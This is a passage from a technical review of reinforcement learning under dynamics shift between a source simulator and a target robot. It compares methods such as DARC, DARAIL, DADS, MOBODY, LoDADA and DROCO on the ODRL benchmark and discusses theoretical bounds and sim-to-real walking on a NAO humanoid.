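More target data barely changed DARC's returns, so a shortage of data does not explain its failure on these tasks. DARAIL has a clear lead on the half cheetah and the walker, but on the ant its lead is only 410, with a standard deviation of 872 across its runs.

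### The error bound and the bounded weight

Guo and colleagues prove a bound for DARAIL that no longer requires the best target policy to be in the no-exploit set. In outline,

best target return − DARAIL's return ≤ DARC's training error in the source + C × (imitation error + sampling error)

C measures how hard it is to express the reward in terms of the discriminator. The imitation error includes the closest match that any policy could achieve between its states in the target and DARC's in the source. One part of the sampling error is

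(6W + 1) × Δ × √(ln(4/δ)/(2m))

W is the largest possible density ratio, Δ is the largest discriminator output, m is the number of demonstration samples, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails.

With Δ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 20 demonstrations of 1,000 steps (m = 20,000), this part of the bound is about 0.32 if W is 5, as on the ant with a freezing probability of 0.8. It is about 6.3 if W is 100, the upper limit at which Guo and colleagues clipped the weights in their experiments. The distance between two sets of state pairs can't exceed 2 on this scale, so the bound guarantees nothing at W = 100.

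The bounded weight assumption, which Guo and colleagues call mild, is stricter than the support condition. It requires the source to produce every target transition with at least 1/W of its target probability. A permanently disabled source thigh never produces the swings that the target thigh can make, so no finite W exists and the theorem does not cover the half cheetah experiment. Clipping the estimated weights keeps training stable but doesn't add the missing transitions.

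The proof also assumes that an ideal DARC policy earns as much in the source as the best target policy earns in the target, because it can generate the same trajectories in the source. The theorem can therefore hold even if the best target policy fails in the source, as long as some other policy can reproduce its trajectories there. No source policy can reproduce the trajectories of a half cheetah whose best target gait swings the thigh.

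### Where imitation runs out

DARAIL trains its new policy only on source transitions and uses the target steps only to estimate ρ. On the half cheetah, the policy can therefore learn to run well without the thigh but can't learn to use the thigh. The ant and the walker are easier because their joints worked a fifth of the time in the source domain, so the training data contain some examples of what the joints can do.

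Guo and colleagues acknowledge that poor demonstrations are another problem. With the ant at half gravity, DARC earned 348 in the source but 2,058 in the target. DARAIL imitated the weak source runs and scored 990 in the target, less than half of DARC's score there. They also avoided permanent damage to the ant and the walker because they needed a source in which DARC could produce runs worth imitating.

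Even a good demonstration may be impossible to follow in the target, for example when a robot is in mid-air under stronger gravity. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) handles such cases by training an intermediate "advisor" policy to find a reachable state close to the demonstrated one. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes an inverse dynamics model that outputs "None" when no action produces the demonstrated move, so that the learner can discard that demonstration, but such a model is hard to learn accurately. Both approaches deal with moves that the learner can't make, whereas the dead thigh poses the opposite problem of moves missing from the demonstrations.

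### Learning what only the target can do

FOOD, a method by Daoudi and colleagues, reverses the direction of imitation. It records a few trajectories in the target, then trains the policy in the source and rewards it for producing similar transitions. This steers the policy away from source behaviour that the target can't reproduce. But a source robot whose thigh doesn't work can't imitate a target trajectory that uses the thigh, so FOOD has the same limit as DARAIL in this case.

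Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, address the missing transitions directly. Their bound on the difference between source and target returns has a separate term for them, which grows with the probability that the target reaches a state the source can't and with the value of that state. Their method, DADS, has three stages:

1. Sample source transitions more often if they suit the target, using a softened density ratio. With the usual settings, a ratio of 4 gives a transition about twice the normal weight.
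2. Blend each sampled source transition with a target transition by taking a weighted average of their states, actions, rewards and next states.
3. Apply DARC's reward correction to the resulting data and train on it.

If the thigh stays still in a source transition and turns by 10 degrees in a target transition, an equal blend of the two turns it by 5 degrees. The source could not have produced this movement, and the target might not produce it either. Le Pham Van and colleagues draw the blending weight from a distribution that favours the extremes, so about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% source or at least 90% target.

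DADS was tested on four simulated robots, with different random noise added to the next states in each domain and the overlap between those states reduced in three stages. DARC and importance weighting got much worse as the overlap shrank. DADS beat fine-tuning in nine of the twelve cases and beat training only in the target domain in six. Fine-tuning did better than DADS on the half cheetah when the overlap was small, perhaps because a fall never ends that robot's episodes. These tests varied the noise around each movement and did not remove a whole capability, such as the ability to move a thigh.

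DADS needs continuing access to the target because its blends can't extend beyond the target transitions it has collected. Fine-tuning and methods that train their critics partly on target data also need this access, and earlier tests of such methods often allowed 100,000 target steps. MOBODY, by Guo and colleagues, needs only 5,000 recorded target transitions, but if the thigh isn't used in any of them, its learned model's predictions of what the thigh does are guesses.

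An agent that can act in the target domain can test which behaviors work there. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) estimates the gap in dynamics and encourages the policy to explore where the gap is large, whereas DARC discourages the agent from entering those regions. With this kind of exploration, a robot whose thigh works only in the target would try using it there, which takes real interaction steps and may cause some falls.

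The source domain can still reduce the number of real-world steps this exploration takes. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) trains a set of exploratory policies in the simulator, runs them in the real world, and trains the final policy on the data they collect. For environments whose dynamics have a simple structure called low rank, the paper proves that the number of real-world steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Deploying the simulator's policy directly, or learning without a simulator, can take exponentially more steps.

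*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, a learner with source data needs as much target experience as one without it. It also proves that source data can reduce the amount needed under more practical conditions.

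## Results by kind and size of shift

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose their own test tasks, and the choice affects the results. For example, DARC did well when a joint failed in the target domain and badly when gravity changed. Lyu and colleagues built the ODRL benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks with the same code base. They also used it to check whether methods designed for dynamics shift beat ordinary algorithms that ignore it.

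### The ODRL benchmark

ODRL has 122 tasks. In each one, the source is a standard simulated environment and the target is an altered version of it.

| Environment | Tasks | What changes | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four walking robots | 80 | Friction or gravity | 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the source value |
| | | Joint range or limb size | Easy, medium, hard |
| Ant in a maze | 18 | Layout of the walls | Six layouts in each of three maze sizes |
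| Robot hand | 24 | Joint range or finger size | 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of the source value |

For the walking robots, the easy, medium and hard levels usually shrink a joint's range or a limb's size to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 times the original. For example, the ant's hips normally turn 30 degrees each way, and the three levels limit them to 24, 15 and 6 degrees. The torsos of the hopper and the walker instead grow to as much as 2.5 times their normal size.

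In the main experiment, each method trained for a million steps in the source domain and 100,000 in the target domain, with five runs per task. Running all 122 tasks would have taken too much compute, so Lyu and colleagues used 16 locomotion tasks with the ant and the walker, four mazes, and four hand tasks at the easy level.

Jiafei Lyu is the first author of both ODRL and PAR, and two of VGDF's authors also worked on the benchmark. There is little sign that this overlap favoured either method. ODRL uses the same settings for nearly all tasks, so PAR's penalty weight stayed at 0.1, whereas PAR's own paper picked the best of four values for each task. The benchmark paper reports its scores only in charts, which show which methods did well more clearly than they show the margins between them.

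### When both domains are online

No method was best on every kind of task. PAR, which penalises prediction errors, did best on the walking robots, and VGDF, which filters transitions by value, did about as well. Both did poorly on the hand tasks, where only DARC and importance weighting did comparatively well. No method earned a meaningful return in any maze.

A policy's return in the source was a poor guide to its return in the target. On the ant at half the normal friction, VGDF did well in the target and badly in the source, while DARC and importance weighting did the reverse. The other methods generally did well in both.

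Lyu and colleagues also conclude that importance weighting is a poor choice in the online setting, because it often did worse than DARC. Their version limits every weight to between 0.0001 and 1, so it can reduce the influence of a source transition but not increase it. In the DARAIL experiments described earlier, importance weighting with weights of up to 100 beat DARC on seven of eight tasks, so the conclusion may apply only when weights are capped as low as 1.

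### Tasks that are hard without any shift

The methods in the online test might have failed in the mazes even if the two mazes had been identical, because the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, which makes a maze hard to learn. All of these methods build on soft actor-critic. When Lyu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic directly in the target mazes to record data, it still hadn't reached the goal after five million steps. They nevertheless take the maze results as a sign that policies adapt badly to new barriers.

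The hand tasks have a similar problem. Soft actor-critic learned nothing useful from five million steps in the target domain alone, so Lyu and colleagues recorded the hand datasets with DARC, which also trains in the source domain. Source training evidently helps on these tasks, since DARC succeeded.

It is less clear that DARC's reward correction caused its better results. DARC and importance weighting both train their critics only on source transitions, whereas PAR, VGDF and plain mixing take half of each batch from the target. If the agent rarely succeeds in the target, the critic may learn very little from the target transitions. Lyu and colleagues explain the failures differently. PAR's value estimates rose far too high on the hand tasks, which they attribute to a poor penalty, and VGDF needs a model of the target dynamics, which is hard to learn for a hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

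### Plain mixing and fine-tuning

Lyu and colleagues were most surprised by how well soft actor-critic did under many kinds of shift when trained on source and target data together, with no correction. Fine-tuning did well on some tasks but often fell short when gravity or limb size changed.

Plain mixing gives target data extra weight because each batch contains 128 transitions from each domain, although the source supplies ten times as many. By the end of training, the learner samples each stored target transition ten times as often as each source transition. With a million source transitions and only 5,000 from the target, it samples each target transition 200 times as often.

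Xu and colleagues had already found something similar while developing VGDF. They switched off its value filter and trained on every source transition. This version did exceptionally well when the target robot had restricted joints but failed when it had altered limbs. They reported the unfiltered version as a test of VGDF's components, so it doesn't appear among the rival methods in their main comparison.

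Fine-tuning the source policy beat VGDF on two of the eight tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that a policy trained in the source domain already produces long, coordinated movements, which help it explore the target domain efficiently. Without fine-tuning, the source policy barely worked on any task.

Results for joint and limb shifts differed much less when the source was a fixed dataset. The table shows average returns from tests on three robots, using the version of VGDF with behaviour cloning.

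| Change in the target | Source data only | Plain mixing | VGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted joint | 912 | 1,918 | 3,540 |
| Altered limb | 578 | 1,742 | 3,421 |

Under both changes, plain mixing did worse on the walker than training on the source data alone. With a restricted thigh joint, plain mixing had a return of 709, compared with 1,453 for source data alone. So the online result doesn't establish that plain mixing is generally safe for joint damage.

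Lyu and colleagues also tested training with a fixed source dataset and online interaction with the target environment. Better source data did not reliably improve the target policy. Expert data often led to worse policies than medium-quality data, perhaps because an expert's movements are closely adapted to the source robot. Methods that lowered the value of unfamiliar actions could do better with expert data than methods that copied the expert's actions.

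RLPD, an algorithm for combining recorded data with new experience, was the strongest method on many of these tasks, although it has no correction for dynamics shift. It trains ten critics and normalises the signals inside its networks, which limits inflated value estimates. It was also the only method that did consistently well on many of the hand tasks with expert source data. Lyu and colleagues suggest building future methods for such tasks on RLPD instead of soft actor-critic.

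The following table shows the results with both domains online. Entries come from Lyu and colleagues unless another source is given, and a dash means that the papers' discussion does not address that combination specifically.

| Shift | Plain mixing | Fine-tuning | DARC | VGDF | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All locomotion shifts | Good on many tasks | Good on some tasks | – | Close to PAR | Best overall |
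| Friction (ant at half the normal level) | Generally good | Generally good | Weak | Strong | Generally good |
| Gravity | – | Often falls short | Fails on two robots at 1.5 times normal (DARAIL experiments) | – | – |
| Joint range | Exceptionally good (Xu and colleagues) | – | – | – | – |
| Limb size | Fails (Xu and colleagues) | Often falls short | Weak on the ant with all legs halved | – | – |
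| Joint and limb tasks together | – | Beats VGDF on two of eight (Xu and colleagues) | Competitive on two of eight (Xu and colleagues) | Matches or beats training on ten times the target data on four of eight (Xu and colleagues) | Best on six of eight (PAR's own paper) |
| Maze layout | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hand joints and finger size | Poor | Poor | Comparatively good | Poor | Poor |

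### When both datasets are fixed

Several methods from earlier sections use ODRL's fixed datasets, and two of the papers on these methods cover enough tasks to compare kinds of shift. The agent can't act in either domain in these two papers, so their results don't update the online results above.

In the first paper, MOBODY, Guo and colleagues learn a model of the target domain and use it to generate new experience. The table shows the paper's normalized scores, averaged for each kind of shift. For joint, limb and hand shifts, the averages cover the medium and hard levels. Plain mixing here means training IQL on the source and target datasets together.

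| Shift (tasks) | Plain mixing | DARA | BOSA | SRPO | REAG | MOBODY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction (16) | 33.6 | 33.6 | 31.9 | 20.1 | 32.0 | 47.1 |
| Gravity (16) | 22.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 | 29.7 | 42.1 |
| Joint range (16) | 44.5 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 38.6 | 43.0 | 55.3 |
| Limb size (16) | 25.8 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 20.8 | 17.7 | 39.4 |
| Hand joints (4) | 31.4 | 31.6 | 23.5 | 8.2 | 46.9 | 38.1 |
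| Finger size (4) | 43.8 | 31.4 | 22.8 | 4.6 | 40.1 | 45.2 |

The second paper, *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tests LoDADA, which filters source data separately in each region of the state space. These averages come from its results on the walking robots and the medium-sized mazes.

| Shift (tasks) | Plain mixing | DARA | IGDF | OTDF | DmC | LoDADA |
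|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction (16) | 34.0 | 33.8 | 34.3 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| Gravity (16) | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| Limb size (16) | 22.9 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 28.2 | 24.5 | 37.4 |
| Maze layout (12) | 63.6 | 48.0 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 23.5 | 67.9 |

Plain mixing's 2024 result compares well with those of the older methods. DARA, which applies DARC's correction to recorded data, scores within about a point of plain mixing for every shift applied to the walking robots. SRPO, which rewards visiting states that good policies share, scores lower than plain mixing in every row of the first table.

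MOBODY and LoDADA beat plain mixing on average in every row, and their advantage is larger for gravity and limb size than for friction. MOBODY's average is higher than plain mixing's by 85% for gravity, 53% for limbs, 40% for friction and 24% for joints. LoDADA's is higher by about 60% for gravity and limbs and 18% for friction. This pattern makes some sense, because gravity and leg length matter at every step. It also partly agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that plain mixing performs better with joint limits than with altered limbs.

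The two papers do not independently confirm the baseline scores. They share two authors, and on 15 of the 32 gravity and friction tasks they print the same pair of averages for plain mixing and DARA with the labels swapped. On the walker at twice the normal friction, for example, the MOBODY paper gives 65.4 for plain mixing and 72.9 for DARA, while the LoDADA paper gives the reverse. At least one paper must have mislabelled these results. The two methods have almost the same average, so the error hardly affects the comparison with newer methods, but it is unclear which of the two is better on any of those 15 tasks.

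### Mazes and hands with recorded data

Plain mixing reached the goal in about 64% of maze runs, compared with almost none for the online methods. The source datasets show an ant finding its way to various goals, so the learner doesn't have to discover a route by chance. This supports the view that the online methods failed at exploration, which seems harder than learning to cope with moved walls.

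LoDADA reached the goal slightly more often, in 68% of runs, and beat plain mixing in nine of twelve tests. DARA did worse than plain mixing in eleven of the twelve. Its penalty may be too large for a task with so little reward. The experiments clip the correction to between −10 and 10 and multiply it by 0.1, so a single mismatched transition can reduce the reward by 1, the full reward for reaching the goal.

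Guo and colleagues found that no method was clearly best on the hand tasks. REAG, which corrects the returns of source runs, had the highest total because of its results with a restricted hand holding a pen. It scored 62.4 on the medium version of that task, compared with 37.7 for MOBODY and 24.3 for plain mixing. When the fingers were shorter, plain mixing came within two points of MOBODY and beat REAG.

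In LoDADA's own tests, its total score on the hand tasks was 22% higher than that of OTDF, the next best method. The source data in these tests came from human demonstrations, so the scores can't be compared directly with those from other experiments.

### What makes a shift large

ODRL labels shifts by how much a simulator setting changes. The table shows how plain mixing and MOBODY performed as Guo and colleagues changed gravity and friction. Each figure is an average over the four walking robots.

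| Multiple of the source value | Gravity: plain mixing | Gravity: MOBODY | Friction: plain mixing | Friction: MOBODY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 28.0 | 48.9 |
| 0.5 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |
| 2 | 27.6 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 50.7 | 16.5 | 31.5 |

Plain mixing did worst at the extremes, where MOBODY gained the most. DARA stayed within five points of plain mixing at every level, so its penalty didn't become more useful as the shift grew.

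Many individual tasks did not follow the pattern of lower scores under larger shifts. Lyu and colleagues found that almost every method did well on the ant with severely restricted ankles, which can turn through only 8 degrees instead of 40. In Guo and colleagues' tests, when the half cheetah's torso went from half to a fifth of its normal size, plain mixing's score rose from 1.9 to 27.8 and MOBODY's from 23.9 to 40.5. The LoDADA experiments show the same reversal.

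A larger shift can make the right choice easier to find. In the earlier example, a knee gait is worth 100 in the source and 20 in the target, while a stiff gait is worth 70 in both. If plain mixing gives the two domains equal weight, the agent values the knee gait at 60 and correctly picks the stiff one. If milder damage lets the knee gait earn 50 in the target, its mixed value rises to 75, and the agent picks it and earns 50 instead of 70. Real training does the same averaging at each step, rather than choosing between whole gaits.

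Part of the confusion comes from normalized scores, which compare a policy with an expert whose return can change with the shift. For the half cheetah, the reference expert in the LoDADA paper earns 7,357 at half the normal friction and 41,697 at a tenth, the larger shift. Plain mixing's return nearly doubled, from about 4,930 at half friction to about 9,660 at a tenth, but its normalized score fell from 68.3 to 23.7 because the expert's return rose much more.

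The hopper has the opposite problem, because its reference expert scores 3,234 at every level of gravity and friction, the same as on the normal robot. At five times normal gravity, every method in both papers scored between 7 and 10. If no hopper can move much at that gravity, these methods may already be near the best possible score, and the task is no use for comparing them.

A larger shift sometimes produces a higher return, not just a higher score. In the LoDADA experiments, plain mixing on the ant scored 10.5 at half gravity, with a return of about 160, and 31.5 at five times normal gravity, with a return of about 1,740.

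### Measuring size by value

Xu and colleagues proposed using VGDF's value comparison to measure a shift. They compute how likely the value of each source next state is, given the values their target models predict, and then average these likelihoods. A higher average means the two domains affect future reward more similarly.

By this measure, the ant with restricted joints was further from the source than the ant with altered limbs. Yet Xu and colleagues say plain mixing handled joint limits so well because those limits cause the smaller shift. Both claims could be true if the ant is an exception or if "smaller" refers to single-step movement, but Xu and colleagues don't test either possibility, so their explanation is weak.

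The measure also depends on how well the agent has learned the target domain. The likelihood falls whenever VGDF's target models disagree, which they tend to do where target data is scarce. The measure could therefore overstate the shift when the target robot rarely reaches useful states.

A more practical measure for an engineer deciding whether to use source data would compare three returns in the target domain: that of the unchanged source policy, that of a policy trained only on the available target data, and that of an expert. The first shows how much the shift harms the source policy's performance, and the second shows how much improvement the source data needs to provide. Measuring these two returns requires some testing in the target domain but no model of the dynamics.

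### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

How well plain mixing works depends on the algorithm that uses the mixed data. Guo and colleagues tested it with IQL, MOPO and TD3-BC, which combines value learning with behaviour cloning. Across the eight hand tasks, IQL scored a total of 301 and TD3-BC scored 19. On the half cheetah at five times normal gravity, however, TD3-BC scored 73.8 and IQL scored 44.0.

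Comparing MOBODY with the best of the three ordinary algorithms for each kind of shift is a tougher test. MOPO then replaces IQL as the baseline for gravity, joint and limb shifts, and MOBODY's average lead on joint tasks shrinks from 10.8 points to 7.2. MOBODY still leads by at least 12 points for each of the other three kinds of shift to the walking robots, so the choice of ordinary algorithm doesn't explain most of its gain, at least on those robots.

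Tuning is harder to rule out because the LoDADA paper uses fixed settings for IQL and DARA but chooses from six combinations for LoDADA on the walking robots. If all six were equally good and the paper reported the highest-scoring one on each task, luck would add less than two points per task, since LoDADA's gravity and friction scores typically have a standard deviation of about 3 between runs. LoDADA's average lead over plain mixing is almost ten points.

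The maze comparison is closer, with LoDADA leading plain mixing by about four percentage points. Lyu and colleagues use different IQL settings for mazes than for walking robots, but the LoDADA paper lists only the walking settings, so better settings for plain mixing might close that gap.

Neither paper compares its method with fine-tuning a policy. Guo and colleagues tested a version of MOBODY that trains the dynamics model on source data and fine-tunes it on target data, but they still trained the policy with the rest of MOBODY's method. This version scored 5 to 14 points below full MOBODY on the four tasks they tested. That is little evidence of how well the simpler option would work, which is to train a policy on the source data and then continue training it on the 5,000 target transitions.

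Another missing baseline is a policy trained on the target data alone. It is a serious competitor because it beat plain mixing in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

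## How much target data is needed, and what if the target changes?

Researchers studying dynamics shift limit the target data so that the source stays useful, but their limits differ by a factor of more than thirty.

| Target budget | Where it appears | Robot time at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 10,000 recorded transitions | Most recent offline tests | 1 to 3 minutes |
| A tenth of a standard offline dataset | DARA, IGDF | Several minutes or more |
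| 20,000 to 50,000 steps | DARC and DARAIL with faulty source robots | 7 to 17 minutes |
| 100,000 steps, a tenth of the source budget | VGDF, PAR and ODRL's online tests | 33 minutes |

These times leave out resets, cooling and repairs.

*Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (2024) derives the best weighting between a small target dataset and a large source dataset. Its experiments pair 3,000 to 10,000 target transitions with 80,000 or 100,000 source transitions. The cart with the weak motor gives a simplified picture of the trade-off. Suppose an engineer wants to know how far a command of 1 moves the cart in the target. The source answer is wrong by b = 0.2, and each target measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ = 0.2. With N target measurements, the expected squared error is smallest if the source answer gets a weight of

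(σ²/N) / (σ²/N + b²)

The source should get 20% of the weight with four measurements and 1% with 100. If the source were wrong by only 0.02, it should still get half the weight after 100 measurements. The number of transitions needed to make the source unnecessary therefore depends on how the sampling error in the target data compares with the error in the source. A policy also needs accurate estimates for every posture it will visit, so a few thousand transitions may be too few even when the source is poor.

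### What the source adds to a large target dataset

Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023) developed *H2O+*, a successor to H2O, which combines a live simulator with recorded target data. They tested it with full-sized target datasets. The table gives average returns, with seven to nine altered source robots per row. "Target data only" is the better result from CQL or IQL.

| Robot and target data | Simulator only | Target data only | DARC | H2O | H2O+ |
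|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, medium | 4,594 | 6,066 | 6,054 | 6,896 | 7,187 |
| Half cheetah, medium-replay | 4,594 | 5,774 | 5,863 | 6,573 | 6,947 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 1,865 | 3,390 | 1,624 | 2,738 | 3,596 |

On the walker, both DARC and H2O did worse than an algorithm that never used the simulator, and H2O+ did only 6% better. These are averages, and results varied widely between source robots. With medium data, DARC scored 9,127 when the source half cheetah's thigh was half the normal size, compared with 6,066 from target data alone, but it scored only 724 when the source robot's torso was four times the normal length.

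Some methods limit what they learn from the source. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses weighted source transitions to train the critic, but fits the value function and the policy to target data. This keeps source behaviour out of the policy, but when the target dataset is small, it also narrows the range of actions the policy can learn.

### When source data provably helps

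*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, by Qu, Shi and colleagues, derives how many target steps an agent with a source dataset needs to learn a policy whose return is within ε of the best. In an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number needed without source data grows in proportion to H³SA/ε².

Their first theorem is a lower bound. If the agent knows only a limit on the size of the shift, then in the worst case source data can reduce the number of target steps by at most a constant factor. With H = 20 and ε = 0.01, the theorem applies even if the total variation distance is limited to 0.0012 everywhere.

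The hard cases are targets that differ from the source just enough to change which action is best. Suppose an action succeeds 50% of the time in the source and either 49% or 51% of the time in the target. The agent cannot learn which from any amount of source data. It needs about 10,000 trials in the target to tell with 98% confidence.

The second theorem rules out such cases. It assumes that the dynamics of each state-action pair are either identical in the two domains or differ by a total variation of at least β, and that the agent knows β. It also assumes that some policy can reach any given pair with probability at least σ. Qu and colleagues' algorithm, HySRL, then works as follows:

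1. Explore the target without regard to reward until the estimated dynamics of every pair are accurate to within β/4.
2. Mark a pair as shifted if its source and target estimates differ by more than β/2.
3. Rely on source data for the unmarked pairs and spend the remaining target steps on the marked ones.

If B is the number of shifted pairs, the number of target steps grows as

H³B/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)²

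The first term is the number of target samples needed to learn the shifted pairs, and the second is the number needed to find them. With H = 20, S = 16, A = 4, ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and a shift in 5 of the 64 pairs, the total for β = 0.4 is 13% of the samples needed to learn from scratch, ignoring constants and logarithms. For β = 0.1, it is 88%, because smaller differences take more samples to find. If the estimated number of samples needed to find the shift is too high, HySRL ignores the source data, so in this analysis it never needs more target samples than learning from scratch.

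Qu and colleagues tested HySRL in a gridworld of that size, in which the target had three extra cells that trap the agent. HySRL found the best policy after about a million target steps and learned faster than a standard online algorithm. An incorrect β did little harm. But a million steps is ten times what ODRL allows in the target for a walking robot, and this gridworld has only 16 cells. HySRL learns about each cell separately, whereas a neural network can generalise between similar postures. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting which shifts allow training with less target data than for estimating how much a robot needs. It predicts a greater reduction for a blocked corridor, which affects a few state-action pairs, than for a change in gravity.

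### Training for the worst case

An engineer with no target data can prepare the policy for a whole set of possible targets. Domain randomisation trains for good average performance over such a set, while distributionally robust reinforcement learning trains for the worst member. Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, define the uncertainty set for each state and action as

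all next-state distributions p with D(p, p_source) ≤ ρ

D is a measure such as total variation or KL divergence, and ρ is the radius of the set. The objective is

maximise over policies π: the lowest expected return of π under any dynamics in the set

Suppose a walking robot either stays up or falls at each step. A fast step earns 10 if the robot stays up and −10 if it falls. A slow step earns 6 or −2, and sitting down earns 1 either way. In the simulator, either kind of step ends in a fall 5% of the time. If D is total variation, the worst case adds ρ to that probability. The last column shows what the chosen action earns if the real probability of a fall is 45%.

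| Radius ρ | Fast step, worst case | Slow step, worst case | Choice | Earned in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5.6 | Fast | 1 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 4.8 | Fast | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2.4 | Slow | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | −3 | 0.8 | Sit | 1 |

A radius of 0.1 is too small to include the real target, so the robot makes the same choice as it would without preparing for a shift. A radius of 0.6 makes the policy too conservative for the robot to walk. Even with the right radius, the robot earns less reward if the shift never happens, because it takes the slow step, which earns 5.6 in the original simulator, instead of the fast one, which earns 9.

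The choice of D also determines which outcomes the set can contain. A KL set contains only outcomes that the simulator can already produce. If the simulated knee never sticks, training on a KL set of any radius won't prepare the robot for a sticking knee, whereas a total variation set will include that fault. The standard definition of the set also lets the worst case vary independently across state-action pairs. The set therefore includes robots whose faults appear wherever they do the most damage, which makes the policy more cautious than a single lasting fault would require.

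Ramesh and colleagues reduce how much simulation this approach needs. Their algorithm repeatedly queries the simulator at the state and action where its model's predictions are most uncertain, then trains a robust policy on the finished model. Their bound on the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of states, but for KL sets it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

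A cruder way to prepare is to add random noise to the actions during training. Hanna, Desai and colleagues tested this in *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning* (2021) on a simulated NAO, a small humanoid robot. They tuned its walk in one simulator and measured its speed in a more accurate one, with ten attempts per method.

| Method | Average gain in speed | Attempts that produced no stable improvement |
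|---|---|---|
| Unchanged simulator | 11.1% | 7 |
| Noise on actions, no target data | 18.9% | 5 |
| GAT, with 50 target runs | 22.5% | 1 |

Training with noise gave most of the gain in speed without any target data, but it still failed half the time. In tests on a pendulum and a half cheetah, Desai and colleagues found that it worked well only at particular noise levels, much as a robust policy depends on the radius of its uncertainty set.

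### When the target changes after training

A robot's joints wear, so the target domain can change after an agent has adapted to it. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how well policies cope with such changes after adapting. They used IGDF, the contrastive filter, to train a hopper on expert data from the target and from a source robot with restricted joints. When they then restricted the target robot's joints too, the score fell by 40.9% under a medium restriction and 72.4% under a hard one.

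With only a tenth of the target data, the losses were larger at every level. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the small dataset's dynamics. Even the best policy may hop more slowly on stiff joints, so some of the loss may be unavoidable, but that wouldn't explain why less training data makes the loss larger.

Their remedy, DROCO, changes the value that the critic learns from each source transition. Target transitions keep the usual r + γV(s′). For source transitions, the "robust cross-domain Bellman operator" uses

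r + γ × (lowest V of any state within distance ε of s′)

If ε is large enough to cover the states the robot would have reached under the target dynamics, this value cannot overestimate how well the robot would do in the target. A somewhat larger ε also allows for later changes in the target, but makes the estimate more pessimistic.

This operator protects against small changes to the next state at every step, but not against rare large ones. Qiao and colleagues present it as equivalent to a worst case over all dynamics within a Wasserstein distance of ε, but that distance limits only how far next states move on average. Suppose the next state is at position 0 and worth 10, any position from 5 onwards is a fall worth 0, and ε is 1. The operator considers only moves of up to 1, which leave the value at 10. Dynamics that send the robot to position 5 a fifth of the time also move the next state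 by 1 on average, but they lower the expected value to 8.

In practice, DROCO replaces the neighbourhood with predictions from several models trained on the target data. The critic learns from

r + γ × [V(s′) − β × (V(s′) − lowest V among the predictions)]

If the source next state has a value of 80 and the predicted states have values of 79, 76 and 70, DROCO uses 70 at β = 1 and 75 at β = 0.5. It also limits the influence of very large errors by making the critic's loss linear instead of quadratic beyond a threshold δ. The models disagree mostly where target data is scarce, so their lowest prediction reflects gaps in the data more than the ways a robot might wear out.

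On 16 tasks where the source had restricted joints and the target was unchanged, DROCO had a total normalized score of 1,105, compared with 970 for OTDF, 964 for IGDF, 925 for plain mixing with IQL and 923 for DARA. DROCO scored highest on nine of the tasks.

The perturbation tests in the main comparison used a half cheetah trained with expert source data. Qiao and colleagues report percentage losses, so the scores in the table are calculated from those losses and the results on the unchanged target.

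| Test condition | IGDF | OTDF | DROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged target | 47.6 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
| Slightly altered limbs | 10.0 | 29.9 | 39.0 |
| Next state moved to minimise value, largest scale | 7.6 | 21.0 | 41.9 |

DROCO scores 12 points lower than OTDF when the target stays the same, but 9 to 21 points higher when it changes. Its score fell least under a slight joint restriction, by 19%, compared with 42% for altered limbs. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the source data already contained a joint restriction but no altered limbs. If so, DROCO's robustness comes partly from training on a similar fault.

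### A walking humanoid

Hanna and colleagues made the most efficient use of real data with GAT, which alters the actions in a simulator so that it reproduces the target's movements. They started from a hand-written walking controller that teams had used in robot-football championships. It had 15 adjustable settings and moved the physical NAO robot at 19.5 cm per second.

They recorded 15 walks of about 20 seconds each, used them to correct the simulator, and searched for better settings in 30,000 simulated walks. They then tried ten candidates on the robot, five times each. The best walked at 26.3 cm per second. A second round, with 15 new recordings, raised the speed to 28.0 cm per second, 43% faster than the original controller.

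In another test, the robot had to learn to walk with a much simpler policy that at first did not move it at all. With ten recordings, GAT's policies moved it forward by 5 cm on average, compared with 1.3 cm without GAT. Hanna and colleagues stopped at ten because the motors then began to heat up, which changes how the joints move, so further recordings would have come from a target with different dynamics.

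Desai and colleagues also used the NAO to test GAT and SGAT, which models randomness, on uneven ground. After one round of correction, GAT's policy fell in six of ten trials and SGAT's in none. A second round raised their speed to about 18 cm per second, but GAT's policy then fell in every trial and SGAT's fell once. More target data and training made GAT's policy less stable because its model still left out the randomness.

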